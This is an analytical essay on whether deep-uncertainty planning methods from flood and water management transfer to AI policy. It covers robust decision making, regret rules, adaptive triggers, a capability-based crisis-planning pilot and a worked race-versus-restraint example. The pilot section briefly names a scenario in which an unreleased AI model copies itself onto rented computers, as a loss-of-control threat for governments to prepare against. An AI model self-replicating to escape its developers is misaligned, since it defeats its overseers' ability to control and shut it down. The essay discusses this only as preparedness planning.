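# Whether planning methods built for floods and water supply transfer to AI: physical, strategic and reflexive uncertainty

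## How planning under deep uncertainty works

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of planning methods for choices where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely the possible outcomes are. Planners have used these methods mostly for slow, expensive projects such as reservoirs, flood defences and power systems. One of the best known is Robust Decision Making (RDM), which came out of arguments over combat simulations at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND analysts now apply RDM to water resources, energy and coastal resilience, according to the organisation's *Expert Insights* series.

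A few writers propose using the same methods for AI. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that leading AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little preparation for when prevention fails. It presents RDM as an alternative to planning around contested forecasts. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of futures on which think tanks could test their plans. Its author knew of nobody already doing this for AI governance.

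Critics doubt that uncertainty about AI resembles uncertainty about floods and water supply. A city's sea wall doesn't change how fast the sea rises, but a rival AI company, a foreign government or an attacker may study a plan and act differently because of it. Forecasts about AI can also change the investment and laws they predict, and decisions may be due within months. Whether the planning methods transfer to AI despite these differences depends a good deal on how they work.

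### From predicting to testing

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the usual definition: uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model that describes the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. A city on an estuary can face all three problems at once. Scientists disagree about how fast ice sheets will break up, so there is no single accepted model of sea level. People who use the same model may still disagree about the probability of a metre of rise by 2100. Residents, developers and conservationists value the same salt marsh differently. A car insurer faces shallower uncertainty because, although it does not know who will crash next year, its records show how often crashes happen accurately enough to set premiums.

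The traditional way to plan is to "predict, then act". Experts agree on a forecast, or on a probability $p_i$ for each future $i$, and the planner chooses the plan $x$ with the lowest expected cost, $\sum_i p_i C_i(x)$. A future is one complete set of assumptions about everything the planner does not control; some authors call it a "scenario". This method works well when the probabilities are good. According to Mengesha, when they are disputed, the parties may deadlock over the assumptions, or they may settle on a forecast with too much confidence and the plan fails when events depart from it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust. Opponents of a policy can avoid debating its merits if they can cast doubt on the forecast behind it.

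Methods for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) start with a plan rather than a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts one of them, robust decision making (RDM), with using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Analysts run the plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and only then ask how seriously people take those conditions. People who cannot agree on the odds of a metre of sea-level rise may still find that the same sea wall suits them all.

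### The steps of Robust Decision Making

An RDM study begins with a worksheet called XLRM, which a 2003 book from RAND describes at length. The letters stand for four lists:

- **X**, the exogenous uncertainties: for a flood authority, sea-level rise, storm surges, population growth, the price of concrete.
- **L**, the policy levers: the height of a wall, the position of a gate, a ban on building in low places.
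- **R**, the relationships, usually a computer model, that connect levers and uncertainties to results.
- **M**, the measures by which the parties judge a result: damage, cost, lives, hectares of marsh.

*Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a description of RDM for people working on climate adaptation, explains the "exogenous" factors in the first list, X, as those outside the decision maker's control. Some of these factors, such as storms, are also unaffected by the decision maker's choice, but others may respond to it. A company does not control a competitor's launch date, for example, yet that date may well change when the company changes its own. An analyst who enters the launch date under X will test every plan against the same set of dates, as if the competitor could not react. The analyst can instead include other people's reactions in the model under R, but the worksheet has no separate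 place for them.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, demonstrates the rest of the procedure on a problem RAND researchers first took up around 2000, which was what mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies to use to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers compared four plans (no action, taxes only, subsidies only, and both). Their R was a simulated economy of producers who chose between dirtier and cleaner energy technologies and learned about the cleaner ones partly from each other. The producers reacted to the tax in ways the modellers had specified in advance.

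Next, the analysts run each plan in each future. The tax-and-subsidy model had thirty uncertain inputs, and even three or four values for each would have produced more combinations than any computer could run. The researchers therefore searched for a varied sample of combinations and kept only those that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, which left 1,611 futures. Emissions for the middle of the twenty-first century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures, so matching the past had done little to narrow the range.

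In the third step, called scenario discovery, analysts search the results for what the failures have in common. A popular algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with the whole space of inputs and repeatedly removes thin slices, chosen so that failures make up a larger share of the cases that remain. The result is a short description, such as "the plan fails when demand grows faster than 2 per cent a year and the new reservoir opens late". Analysts judge the description by its coverage, the share of all failures that fit it, and its density, the share of cases fitting it that are failures. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a description fits 160 futures, of which 140 are failures. Its coverage is 70 per cent and its density is 87.5 per cent. Adding another condition would usually raise the density but lower the coverage, and it would make the description harder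 to explain to a water board.

The analysts then show what each plan gains and gives up in the futures where it performs badly, and how probable those futures would have to be before a different plan became the better choice. The parties use this information to redesign the plans, usually by adding steps to take later if conditions change, and then test them again. Officials and interest groups take part throughout this repeated process, and can revise their goals as well as their plans when they see the results.

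### Choosing without probabilities

At some point somebody has to choose. Decision theory offers rules that need no probabilities, and two recur in this literature. Under Abraham Wald's maximin rule the planner takes the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. If $u_i(x)$ is the benefit of plan $x$ in future $i$, the rule is

$$\max_x \min_i u_i(x).$$

Written for costs, it becomes $\min_x \max_i C_i(x)$: make the largest cost as small as possible. Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to look at regret instead, the gap between what a plan achieves in a future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. In costs,

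$$R_i(x) = C_i(x) - \min_z C_i(z),$$

where $z$ runs over all the plans on offer. Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, $\min_x \max_i R_i(x)$.

Minimising regret can be better than minimising the largest cost because some futures are expensive whatever anyone does. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, take the example of a British planner who must decide how much electricity generation to build without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen future includes the cost of a hydrogen network, which is the same whatever power stations are built. A planner who minimised the largest cost could focus on that future just because of the network cost. Regret subtracts the lowest attainable cost in each future, which removes the network cost from the comparison.

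An invented example shows the arithmetic. A town must choose between a low sea wall, a high one, and a low one with foundations strong enough to raise it later. The sea will rise either a little or a lot. Costs include construction and flood damage.

| Plan | Cost, little rise | Cost, much rise | Regret, little rise | Regret, much rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
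| High wall | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Extendable wall | 15 | 45 | 5 | 15 | 15 |

If the sea rises a little, the low wall costs least, at 10, so the high wall has a regret of 20 and the extendable wall a regret of 5. If it rises a lot, the high wall costs least, at 30, and the regret is 70 for the low wall and 15 for the extendable one. A town that follows minimax regret builds the extendable wall, because its largest regret, 15, is the smallest of the three. Under Wald's rule it would build the high wall, whose largest cost is 30, compared with 45 for the extendable wall and 100 for the low one.

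The best choice still depends on the probability of a large rise. Let $p$ be that probability. The expected costs are $10 + 90p$ for the low wall, $30$ for the high wall and $15 + 30p$ for the extendable one. The low wall is cheapest when $p$ is below one in twelve, the high wall when $p$ is above one half, and the extendable wall everywhere between. Council members whose estimates of $p$ range from 10 to 45 per cent can therefore agree on the extendable wall without agreeing on the probability. RDM analysts like to show clients this kind of result.

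Under minimax regret, the choice between two plans can depend on a third that would not itself be chosen, an awkward property that Anderson and Zachary examine at length. Suppose someone proposes to turn the town's low ground into a harbour, at a cost of 60 if the sea rises little and the basin stays too shallow for ships, and 20 if it rises much. The harbour's largest regret is 50, so it would not be chosen. But the best attainable cost under a large rise is now 20, which raises the extendable wall's regret there from 15 to 25. The high wall's largest regret is still 20, so it replaces the extendable wall as the choice. Anderson and Zachary warn that this leaves the decision open to gaming when several firms submit projects. They also show that when planners are setting a single continuous quantity, such as the height of a wall, at most two of the listed futures determine the answer, or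 at most $n+1$ when there are $n$ quantities to set. The method avoids an arbitrary choice of probabilities, but its result may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of extreme cases.

Researchers still use the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests climate policies derived from 100 model structures in the published literature. It averages over uncertain parameters in the ordinary way, treats the disagreement between model structures as deep uncertainty, and ranks the policies by their largest regret. This approach is sensible where probabilities are defensible for some quantities and not for others.

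RDM analysts more often count. They set a level of performance that the parties can accept and ask in how many futures each plan reaches it:

$$\max_x \; \#\{\, i : R_i(x) \le r \,\},$$

where $r$ is the largest regret anyone is prepared to tolerate. (The test can equally use cost, or any other measure.) In the tax-and-subsidy study the combination of both instruments came out as robust by a count of this sort and by minimax regret too. Counting keeps one freak future from dictating the choice, at the price of two judgements that are easy to overlook. One is the cut-off. If the town accepts regrets up to 15, only the extendable wall passes in both futures; if it accepts costs up to 40, only the high wall does. The other judgement lies in the sample. When half the simulated futures contain a fast rise in sea level, fast rises carry half the weight in the count, whether or not anybody meant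 that as a probability.

### Plans that change as conditions change

The extendable wall does well in the example because it puts off part of the decision. An adaptive plan applies that idea throughout. It consists of first steps, a list of things to monitor, and further steps to take if those things change. A signpost is a quantity the planners monitor, and a trigger is the value at which they begin a prepared step. The lead time is the time between reaching a trigger and the prepared step taking effect.

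Lead time decides where the trigger has to sit. If a wall protects a town up to a sea level $h$, the sea rises by $v$ a year, and a new barrier takes $L$ years, work must start when the sea reaches

$$h - vL.$$

Suppose the limit is 100 centimetres above today's sea level, the sea rises half a centimetre a year and the lead time is 30 years. The trigger for a decision is then 85 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, the trigger drops to 70. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on the Thames, shows the same relation in a graph, where a monitored indicator rises towards a threshold and the planner counts back the lead time from the crossing to find the decision date. Because the speed of the rise is uncertain, a cautious planner sets the trigger for a fast rise and accepts some risk of building too early. Mengesha describes a similar dilemma for AI safety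 policies, where false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen.

The usual illustration is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's tidal defences, which benefits 1.42 million people. GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), from the German development agency, traces the plan's origin to doubts about the early 1970s climate assumptions behind the Thames Barrier's 60-year design life, and to an estimated lead time of 20 to 30 years for any major change. The planning project ran from 2003 to 2009. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks signposts such as sea level, the number of homes and the condition of the defences every five years, and revises the plan every ten. The largest decision, what to do about the barrier itself, is still open,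 and the options include an upgrade, a new barrier at one of two sites downstream, and flood storage. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full review moved the deadline for that decision from 2050 to 2040, so that the chosen option can be working by 2070. The same review brought upgrades upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. It also raised the planning time for the defences downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so the agency discovered its underestimate while it still had more than a decade to adjust.

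### Exogenous, strategic and reflexive uncertainty

Exogenous uncertainty is uncertainty about something the planner's choice does not affect. For example, a walker does not know whether it will rain, and carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain.

Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about how other actors will respond to what the planner does, or to what they expect the planner to do. For example, a café owner considering a cut in the price of coffee has to guess whether the café across the street will follow. The rival's prices from last year are a poor guide, because the rival set them in response to a different price.

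Reflexive uncertainty arises when publishing a forecast or plan changes the outcome it describes. This can happen without an opponent. A forecast can make itself false, as when a radio station announces that the ring road is clear and so many drivers head for it that it jams. It can also make itself true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails.

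Strategic and reflexive uncertainty can occur together. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* concedes that AI companies could use a published model to predict what safety think tanks will do, and then reach officials first. This uncertainty is strategic because the companies would be responding as rivals, and reflexive because publishing the model would enable their response.

The distinctions matter because the table of walls assumes that the town's choice of wall does not affect how far the sea rises. Anderson and Zachary state this condition explicitly. They assume a set of futures whose descriptions do not depend on the decision, and they set aside cases in which a decision makes the outcome that favours it more likely. When other actors respond to the decision, the possible futures can differ from one option to another, which is the critics' central objection.

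Part of the evidence on how much of the uncertainty about AI is strategic comes from other fields. Mengesha draws on experiments on climate cooperation, in which players contribute to a common effort to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the threshold's position or consequences are uncertain, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to each player being unsure how the others will respond, and so expecting less from them and giving less. AI developers who disagree about what level of risk is unacceptable, and who cannot see each other's intended responses, would be in a similar position. The analogy is plausible, but the experiments did not involve AI companies.

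Speed is a third difference between sea walls and AI policy, after strategic and reflexive uncertainty, and it is independent of the kind of uncertainty. A flash flood is exogenous and fast, while negotiating a fishing treaty is strategic and can take twenty years. An adaptive plan needs a warning early enough to cover its lead time, which on the Thames is the 30 years between the decision about the barrier and the date when the result must work. The LessWrong proposal imagines a think tank that has two days after a siege of Taiwan begins to bring a prepared policy to the right officials. The proposal warns that where every party keeps its intelligence secret for as long as possible, signposts may be triggered only when it is already time to react, so planners would have to prepare for many futures, most of which will never arrive. According to Mengesha, the institutions behind nuclear safety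 and pandemic response learned to coordinate over decades of practice, but with AI, graver harm and shorter response times may together make that kind of learning too dangerous or too slow.

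## The case that the methods carry over to AI

Supporters of using deep-uncertainty methods for AI argue that an analyst needs only a plan, a set of futures and a way to work out how the plan performs in each one. The methods apply whenever the parties cannot agree on a forecast, whether or not the uncertainty comes from nature, and the parties cannot agree on one for AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

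They also think that governments have already suffered from planning around forecasts in other fields. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19. The country's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials who need a probability to rank a risk will tend to leave out risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

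Lempert makes a broader version of the argument. He describes the present as a time of unprecedented growth in human activity, in which some transformation of society is inevitable and experts are as certain to be surprised as everyone else. He argues that experts should use several models, look for solutions that hold up across them, and develop those solutions with the people they will affect.

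The methods were not originally made for rivers. Supporters cite this history in reply to critics who might accept all the points above but still object that methods made for rivers cannot handle an opponent.

### Planning against an enemy

In the early 1980s, RAND analysts were building computer simulations of combat to advise American officials on weapons and strategy. In April 1982, Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and a British task force sailed to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left about two months for analysis, so colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

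Britain won, but lost a ship to an anti-ship missile that worked better than expected. The developers of RDM later concluded that the sceptics had set the wrong test. A useful simulation would have helped the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them, which even perfect probabilities for the outcome would not have settled. RDM's developers were therefore considering a thinking enemy from the start. The episode doesn't show that RDM can handle such an enemy, because nobody in 1982 ran the kind of analysis its developers came to recommend.

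Assumption-Based Planning offers the supporters better evidence. RAND researchers published it in 1993 to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Critics list a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would make the plan fail, and pick out the ones that could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, the planners prepare signposts to show when the assumption is starting to fail, hedging actions to take if it does, and shaping actions to make failure less likely.

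Shaping actions matter here because the table of sea walls assumed that the choice of plan does not affect the futures, and shaping actions are meant to affect them. An army can influence what a hostile government does by stationing troops near a border, for instance, and a ministry could use shaping actions for AI too. Suppose its emergency plan assumes that companies will report a dangerous incident within a day. The ministry could make this more likely by protecting companies that report promptly from some of the legal consequences. It could hedge with its own monitoring team, and its signpost could be the number of incidents that journalists uncover before companies report them.

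Davis (2012), in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*, shows how far this thinking spread. He lists seven broad ways to deal with uncertainty, including shaping, through alliances and troops stationed abroad, and more familiar ones such as buying time and information. According to Davis, related work at RAND contributed significantly to the Pentagon's strategy of the late 1990s, "Shape, Respond, Prepare Now".

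Davis also describes capabilities-based planning, which the US Department of Defense introduced in 2001. Planners ask which abilities would serve in a wide range of wars, within a budget, instead of preparing for one expected war. He illustrates this with a graph of enemy strength against days of warning. In the mid-to-late 1990s, American forces would have coped with the standard planning case but failed in many cases with short warning. A fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would have made success possible in many more of those cases, though only in favourable circumstances, such as with responsive allies. An analyst who judged that force by the standard case alone would have missed most of its value.

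Davis reports faults in the early practice. Some planners refused to discuss scenarios about particular adversaries, and they often failed to choose what to buy within the available budget. A list of general abilities can let planners avoid thinking about the opponent.

Some of the opponents in Davis's review changed their behaviour in response to policy. In research on border control, analysts found that results were partly unpredictable, in part because drug smugglers adapted. They concluded that success was unlikely unless several agencies acted at once, for example by intercepting more smugglers and also punishing them heavily enough to change their behaviour. A 2002 study of al-Qaeda argued against searching for a single point of vulnerability and recommended pressure on every part of the network, with more effort wherever it worked. In both cases the analysts recommended acting on several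 fronts instead of trying to predict each countermove. That is a reasonable way to plan, but in these cases Davis describes the analysts' advice and does not give evidence that the resulting plans succeeded.

The defence precedent is also less settled than it sounds. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, argues that prediction from models fails when officials most need help, which is when they face many options, complex systems and no agreed probabilities. He wants American security planning to rest on robust decisions instead, which implies that in 2022 it still didn't. In one of his examples, the armed services put great effort into negotiating the Pentagon's official planning scenarios. Once they have approved a set, nobody wants to reopen it, partly because a new scenario might make some service's favourite programme look bad. The scenarios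 were supposed to keep uncertainty in view, but negotiating a fixed set hides it. Ministries and AI companies could easily treat a set of AI futures the same way.

### Models in which people react

The methods can work for AI only if analysts can put people into their models. The tax-and-subsidy study of greenhouse gas emissions did this by simulating producers who learned about cleaner technologies partly from each other. Costs could also fall as more producers adopted a technology. One producer's decision therefore changed both the information and the prices that the next one faced, and adoption could speed itself up or stall.

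The policies also changed in response to conditions. The carbon tax rose at a fixed yearly rate, but never faster than the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and it fell back to its starting level if the economy went into recession. The subsidy ended for good once the new technology won a set share of the market or failed to reach a minimum share after a certain number of years. Taxes alone did best where producers had little trouble coordinating on new technologies and climate damage was small. The combination of taxes and subsidies did best elsewhere, and was only slightly worse where taxes alone did best. The researchers then used a search algorithm to look for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

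This is good evidence that RDM can handle people who influence each other. But the simulated producers treated the policy as fixed, so none of them lobbied against the tax or delayed a purchase to get a larger subsidy. The researchers also left open whether a later legislature would keep the rules set by an earlier one. Companies that make advanced AI models do lobby, and they may well time their decisions around an expected law.

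Military studies divide on the same point. In the late 1990s, RAND researchers published one of the earliest applications of these methods, a study of what mix of weapons to buy. For such work, Davis lists uncertainties such as the reliability of the weapons, the number of flights a day and the schedule for deploying forces. These vary from one future to the next, but none of them describes an enemy who changes tactics after seeing which weapons the United States has bought. Another RAND project, an algorithm called SAGE, did include an enemy who made choices. It tested each strategy against an opponent who used his forces as well as the combat model allowed, and against one who followed his own doctrine. Davis mentions it as a way to reduce the number of cases, since an analyst who can work out the enemy's best move doesn't have to simulate the poor ones.

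An invented example partly shows how much it matters whether the enemy responds or merely varies. A commander has two depots, one in the north and one in the south, and must place guards without knowing which the enemy will attack. The numbers are losses.

| Plan | Attack in the north | Attack in the south | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the north | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Guard the south | 80 | 10 | 80 |
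| Split the guards | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the analyst treats the two attacks as two futures, as if the enemy had decided long ago. Wald's rule picks the split, with a largest loss of 40. Now let the enemy watch where the guards go and then attack the weaker depot. Guarding either one costs 80, splitting still costs 40, and the split is still best. If $C(x,y)$ is the loss when the commander chooses $x$ and the enemy chooses $y$, both versions come down to

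$$\min_x \max_y C(x,y).$$

A planner who lists every possible attack as a future and prepares for the worst has prepared for an enemy who responds. This is probably the supporters' best technical argument. It requires that the list of attacks is complete and that the enemy wants to do as much damage as possible.

It also depends on the decision rule. Suppose the analyst uses RDM's counting rule instead of Wald's, and the commander will accept a loss of 20. Guarding the north keeps the loss within that limit in one of the two futures, and splitting the guards does so in neither. The count therefore favours guarding a single depot, but an enemy who can see the guards will always attack the other one, so the loss will always exceed the limit.

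### Proposals and a first study for AI

Most of the literature applying these methods to AI consists of proposals. Reddel's *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* introduces them to policy researchers as a way to combine simulation with a search for policies that hold up in especially vulnerable scenarios. In a sequel on AI governance, Reddel recommends an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and affect one another. The actors would include developers, regulators, the public and AI systems.

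On the XLRM worksheet, Reddel enters the way developers respond to regulation under R, the relationships, and reserves X for quantities that nothing else in the model affects. This addresses the problem of the competitor's launch date, which an analyst could wrongly enter under X, as if it were weather. An algorithm would then search for combinations of policies that no other combination beats on every goal, and the analysts would test these again in tens of thousands of futures. Reddel calls the modelling examples very rough and preliminary. They show where a response rule would go in the model, but not where an analyst would learn how a particular company responds.

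The LessWrong proposal for exploratory modelling makes its case with the board game Othello. A player asks experts for the likeliest sequence of moves and prepares the whole game around it, and the preparation is worthless as soon as the opponent makes an unlikely move. A wiser player tries out simple policies on a few billion games, such as always turning over the most pieces or always keeping the most moves open. The player learns that the second policy does fairly well until the endgame, and marks the endgame as a signpost. (In the proposal's telling this player loses as well, with more dignity.)

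Othello suits the argument because the opponent answers every move. But a computer can generate the opponent's options in Othello from the rules, while for AI policy somebody has to write them down. The proposal's examples of what to include are whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether the chip factories there survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government would agree to restrict exports of the machines that make them. The proposal also warns that if the approach succeeds and several think tanks adapt the same base model, anything the model leaves out may surprise all of them at once, whereas separate and clumsier plans would probably have failed in different ways.

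At least one RDM study of AI policy existed by then. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures. He distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work from people, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at work they already do. All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or less inequality. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help.

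RDM analysts look for results like this, with one step that suits people with different goals and a second that depends on facts they can investigate. Sytsma says the question is urgent because competition between the United States and China may push AI into the economy before governments have coherent policies. But the uncertainties he names all concern technology and production: rates of automation, productivity gains and how far tasks depend on one another. To test how China would respond to an American incentive, an analyst would also need a response rule.

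### The pilot of capability-based planning

The most direct attempt to apply the defence methods to AI is the August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues. They start from the idea that it is easier to say what a government would have to do in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to get the machines shut down. Officials can check today whether these arrangements exist.

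The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they set three axes with two options each. The axes for cyberattacks are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts by itself or waits for a person's approval. This gives eight combinations per class and 32 in total, and the team's library holds 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers). Where several scenarios fitted one combination, they kept the more severe. The grid is meant to prevent a mistake that American emergency planners made in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism and the list of capabilities drawn from them was also weighted towards terrorism.

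Next they listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario create a need for the capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for how effective the capability would be and one for how much harm its use would do to others.

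A government can apply various decision rules to the finished table. Under the rule the authors call "no-regret", the score of a capability $c$ is the number of scenarios $s$ in which it is applicable ($A$), at least partly effective ($E$) and not severely harmful ($X$):

$$\#\{\, s : A_{cs} = 1,\; E_{cs} \ge 2,\; X_{cs} \le 2 \,\}.$$

This is RDM's counting rule, applied to capabilities instead of plans. The other four rules tighten or change the conditions. One counts only decisive effects ($E = 3$), one accepts only the lowest level of harm, and one requires that the capability has no substitute. The last keeps the no-substitute requirement and counts only scenarios that threaten human existence.

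The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Most of the rules put these 13 in nearly the same order, and mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The team suggests that, if this pattern lasts, a government could begin to prepare before it has decided how much risk to take. Unlike the other rules, the one that counts only decisive effects puts containing deployment first, with a share of 0.32, while mobilising institutions falls to 0.04. In a library of 28 scenarios, those shares would be about nine scenarios and one.

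The agreement among the other rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. All of them require an effectiveness of at least 2. Every scenario that counts under the minimal-harm rule also counts under "no-regret", and every scenario that counts under the existential rule also counts under the substitutes rule. The order changed when the authors changed the standard of effectiveness. A minister who wants broadly useful measures and one who wants the single measure that stops a disaster would still disagree about what to fund first.

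The pilot's raters also judged how often a government would need a capability it could not improvise in time. The figure was 62 per cent of cases for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government that builds only half of the capabilities may get much less than half the protection.

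Mengesha and colleagues do not hold strongly to any of these numbers, and they call their collection of assessments underpowered. They gave the ratings themselves, and since no state has yet handled most of these crises, a judgement that a capability would be effective is an informed guess. The table shows what a government would need, but not what any particular government has. They also set no triggers for when to start building. A full version with several raters would take thousands of judgements, and they think AI models could help with the rating once the models have been checked against human experts.

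The pilot represents hostile people through the axis of intent. Each scenario either contains an attacker or doesn't, and the rater judges a capability against events that the scenario has already laid out. The attacker varies between scenarios, like the attacks in the table of depots, but doesn't change course because the government has acquired a new power. Breadth gives some protection, because a capability that works against two routes in the library keeps its value if an attacker switches from one to the other. The rule for decisive effects gives less of this protection, since it rewards capabilities that work very well in a few scenarios, and a well-informed attacker would avoid those scenarios.

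### Which futures count as plausible

All these studies depend on a list of futures, and RDM analysts usually say that these futures should be "plausible". One objection is that if "plausible" means "probable enough to take seriously", the analyst is using probabilities without stating them. If it means "possible", the list of futures is endless, and any plan will fail in at least one of them.

Supporters can reply that deciding what to leave out requires far less agreement than making a forecast. Two people may put the chance of some event at 5 and 40 per cent and still agree that a plan should survive it. Analysts can also use a range of probabilities and report which plan does best over most of it. On this view, the methods still rely on a rough judgement about probability, but one that people with very different forecasts can share.

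The reply is convincing for the decision to put a future on the list, but less convincing when analysts then count results across the listed futures. Sytsma, for example, measures robustness as the probability of reaching a goal across his scenarios, and that figure depends on which scenarios he ran as well as on the policy. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, without assigned weights, the mix of scenarios in the library becomes the weighting, and that assigning weights would bring back the forecasts they wanted to avoid.

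Advanced AI also lacks a historical record comparable to the one that constrained the climate researchers' 1,611 futures. Those futures had to match past economic data, and technologies in them could not spread faster than the fastest spread on record. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with five descriptions of the world in 2030 published by the British government. Every scenario in the library fitted at least two of them, but most were closer to "Take-off" than to "Slow Burn". An official who expects slow progress could therefore fairly object that the ranking of capabilities leans towards a forecast they do not share.

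## The case that they fail when others respond to the plan

Critics of these methods object to how analysts read the table, even if the list of futures is complete and every number is right. An analyst who works with regret compares the plans within each future and chooses based on all these comparisons. This is sound if the choice of plan does not affect which future arrives. When a rival watches the planner and responds, the choice does affect which future arrives, and the analyst may recommend the wrong plan from a correct table.

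AI developers and governments have rivals who watch them. A critic who says deep-uncertainty methods therefore fail for AI must also show that the rivals' responses are large enough to change which plan is best, and that analysts have no good way to allow for them. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as a case against using the methods for AI. But decision theorists worked out its logic decades ago, and specialists in terrorism risk argued about its practical consequences in the years after the September 2001 attacks.

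### Why racing wins in every column

Suppose a country must decide whether to race a rival towards more advanced AI or hold back and spend longer on safety. The benefits below are invented.

| Plan | Benefit, rival races | Benefit, rival holds back | Regret, rival races | Regret, rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Racing yields 2 more than holding back whatever the rival does, so it is the dominant plan. Its largest regret is zero, so it wins under minimax regret. It also wins under Wald's rule, because racing yields at least 2 and holding back might yield nothing. RDM's count of acceptable futures can't favour holding back either, since racing meets any standard of benefit or regret that holding back meets. Forecasts of the rival's choice don't change the ranking. If the rival holds back with probability $r$, racing has an expected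 benefit of $2 + 8r$ and holding back has one of $8r$, a difference of 2 for any $r$.

That calculation uses the same $r$ for both plans. Now let the rival respond. Say it holds back with probability $p$ if the country races and with probability $q$ if the country holds back. The expected benefit is $2 + 8p$ for racing and $8q$ for holding back, so holding back is better when

$$q - p > 0.25.$$

Suppose the rival would hold back 60 per cent of the time in response to restraint and 10 per cent in response to racing. Holding back then has an expected benefit of 4.8, against 2.8 for racing. Racing is still better in each column, but it makes the worse column much more likely.

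Regret misleads here because it compares each plan with the wrong alternative. Suppose the rival always copies the country. If the country races, the rival races too, and the country gets 2. The table shows no regret for racing, because the country would have got 0 by holding back while the rival raced. But this rival would have held back too, and the country would have got 8, so racing leaves it 6 worse off.

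Adding more futures doesn't solve the problem. An analyst could vary the speed of progress, the supply of chips and the chance of an accident across ten thousand futures, and racing might still score best in every one if the analyst fixes the rival's move before comparing the plans. Scenario discovery would not reveal the error either. If the country wanted a benefit of at least 5, the analyst would find, with perfect coverage and density, that racing fails when the rival races. Officials would then treat the rival's racing as bad luck to prepare for, when their own plan may have caused it.

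How large a response must be to matter depends on the stakes. In the example, holding back lowers the country's payoff by 2 and the rival's restraint raises it by 8, so the threshold is one quarter. If the rival's restraint raised the payoff by 40, because a race between the two risked a catastrophe, a difference of 5 percentage points between $q$ and $p$ would be enough. If it raised the payoff by only 4, the difference would have to exceed 50 points. Two officials with the same opinion of the rival can therefore disagree about whether its responses matter if they disagree about how dangerous a race would be.

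The case for racing stands if the rival cannot observe the country's choice, as when the country holds back in secret, or cannot respond to it. Then $p$ equals $q$, and racing is better by 2. In between, suppose the rival detects and copies the country's choice with probability $s$, and otherwise holds back with a fixed probability $r$. Then $q = s + (1-s)r$ and $p = (1-s)r$, so $q - p = s$. Holding back is therefore better only if the rival would detect and copy it more than a quarter of the time, whatever the value of $r$.

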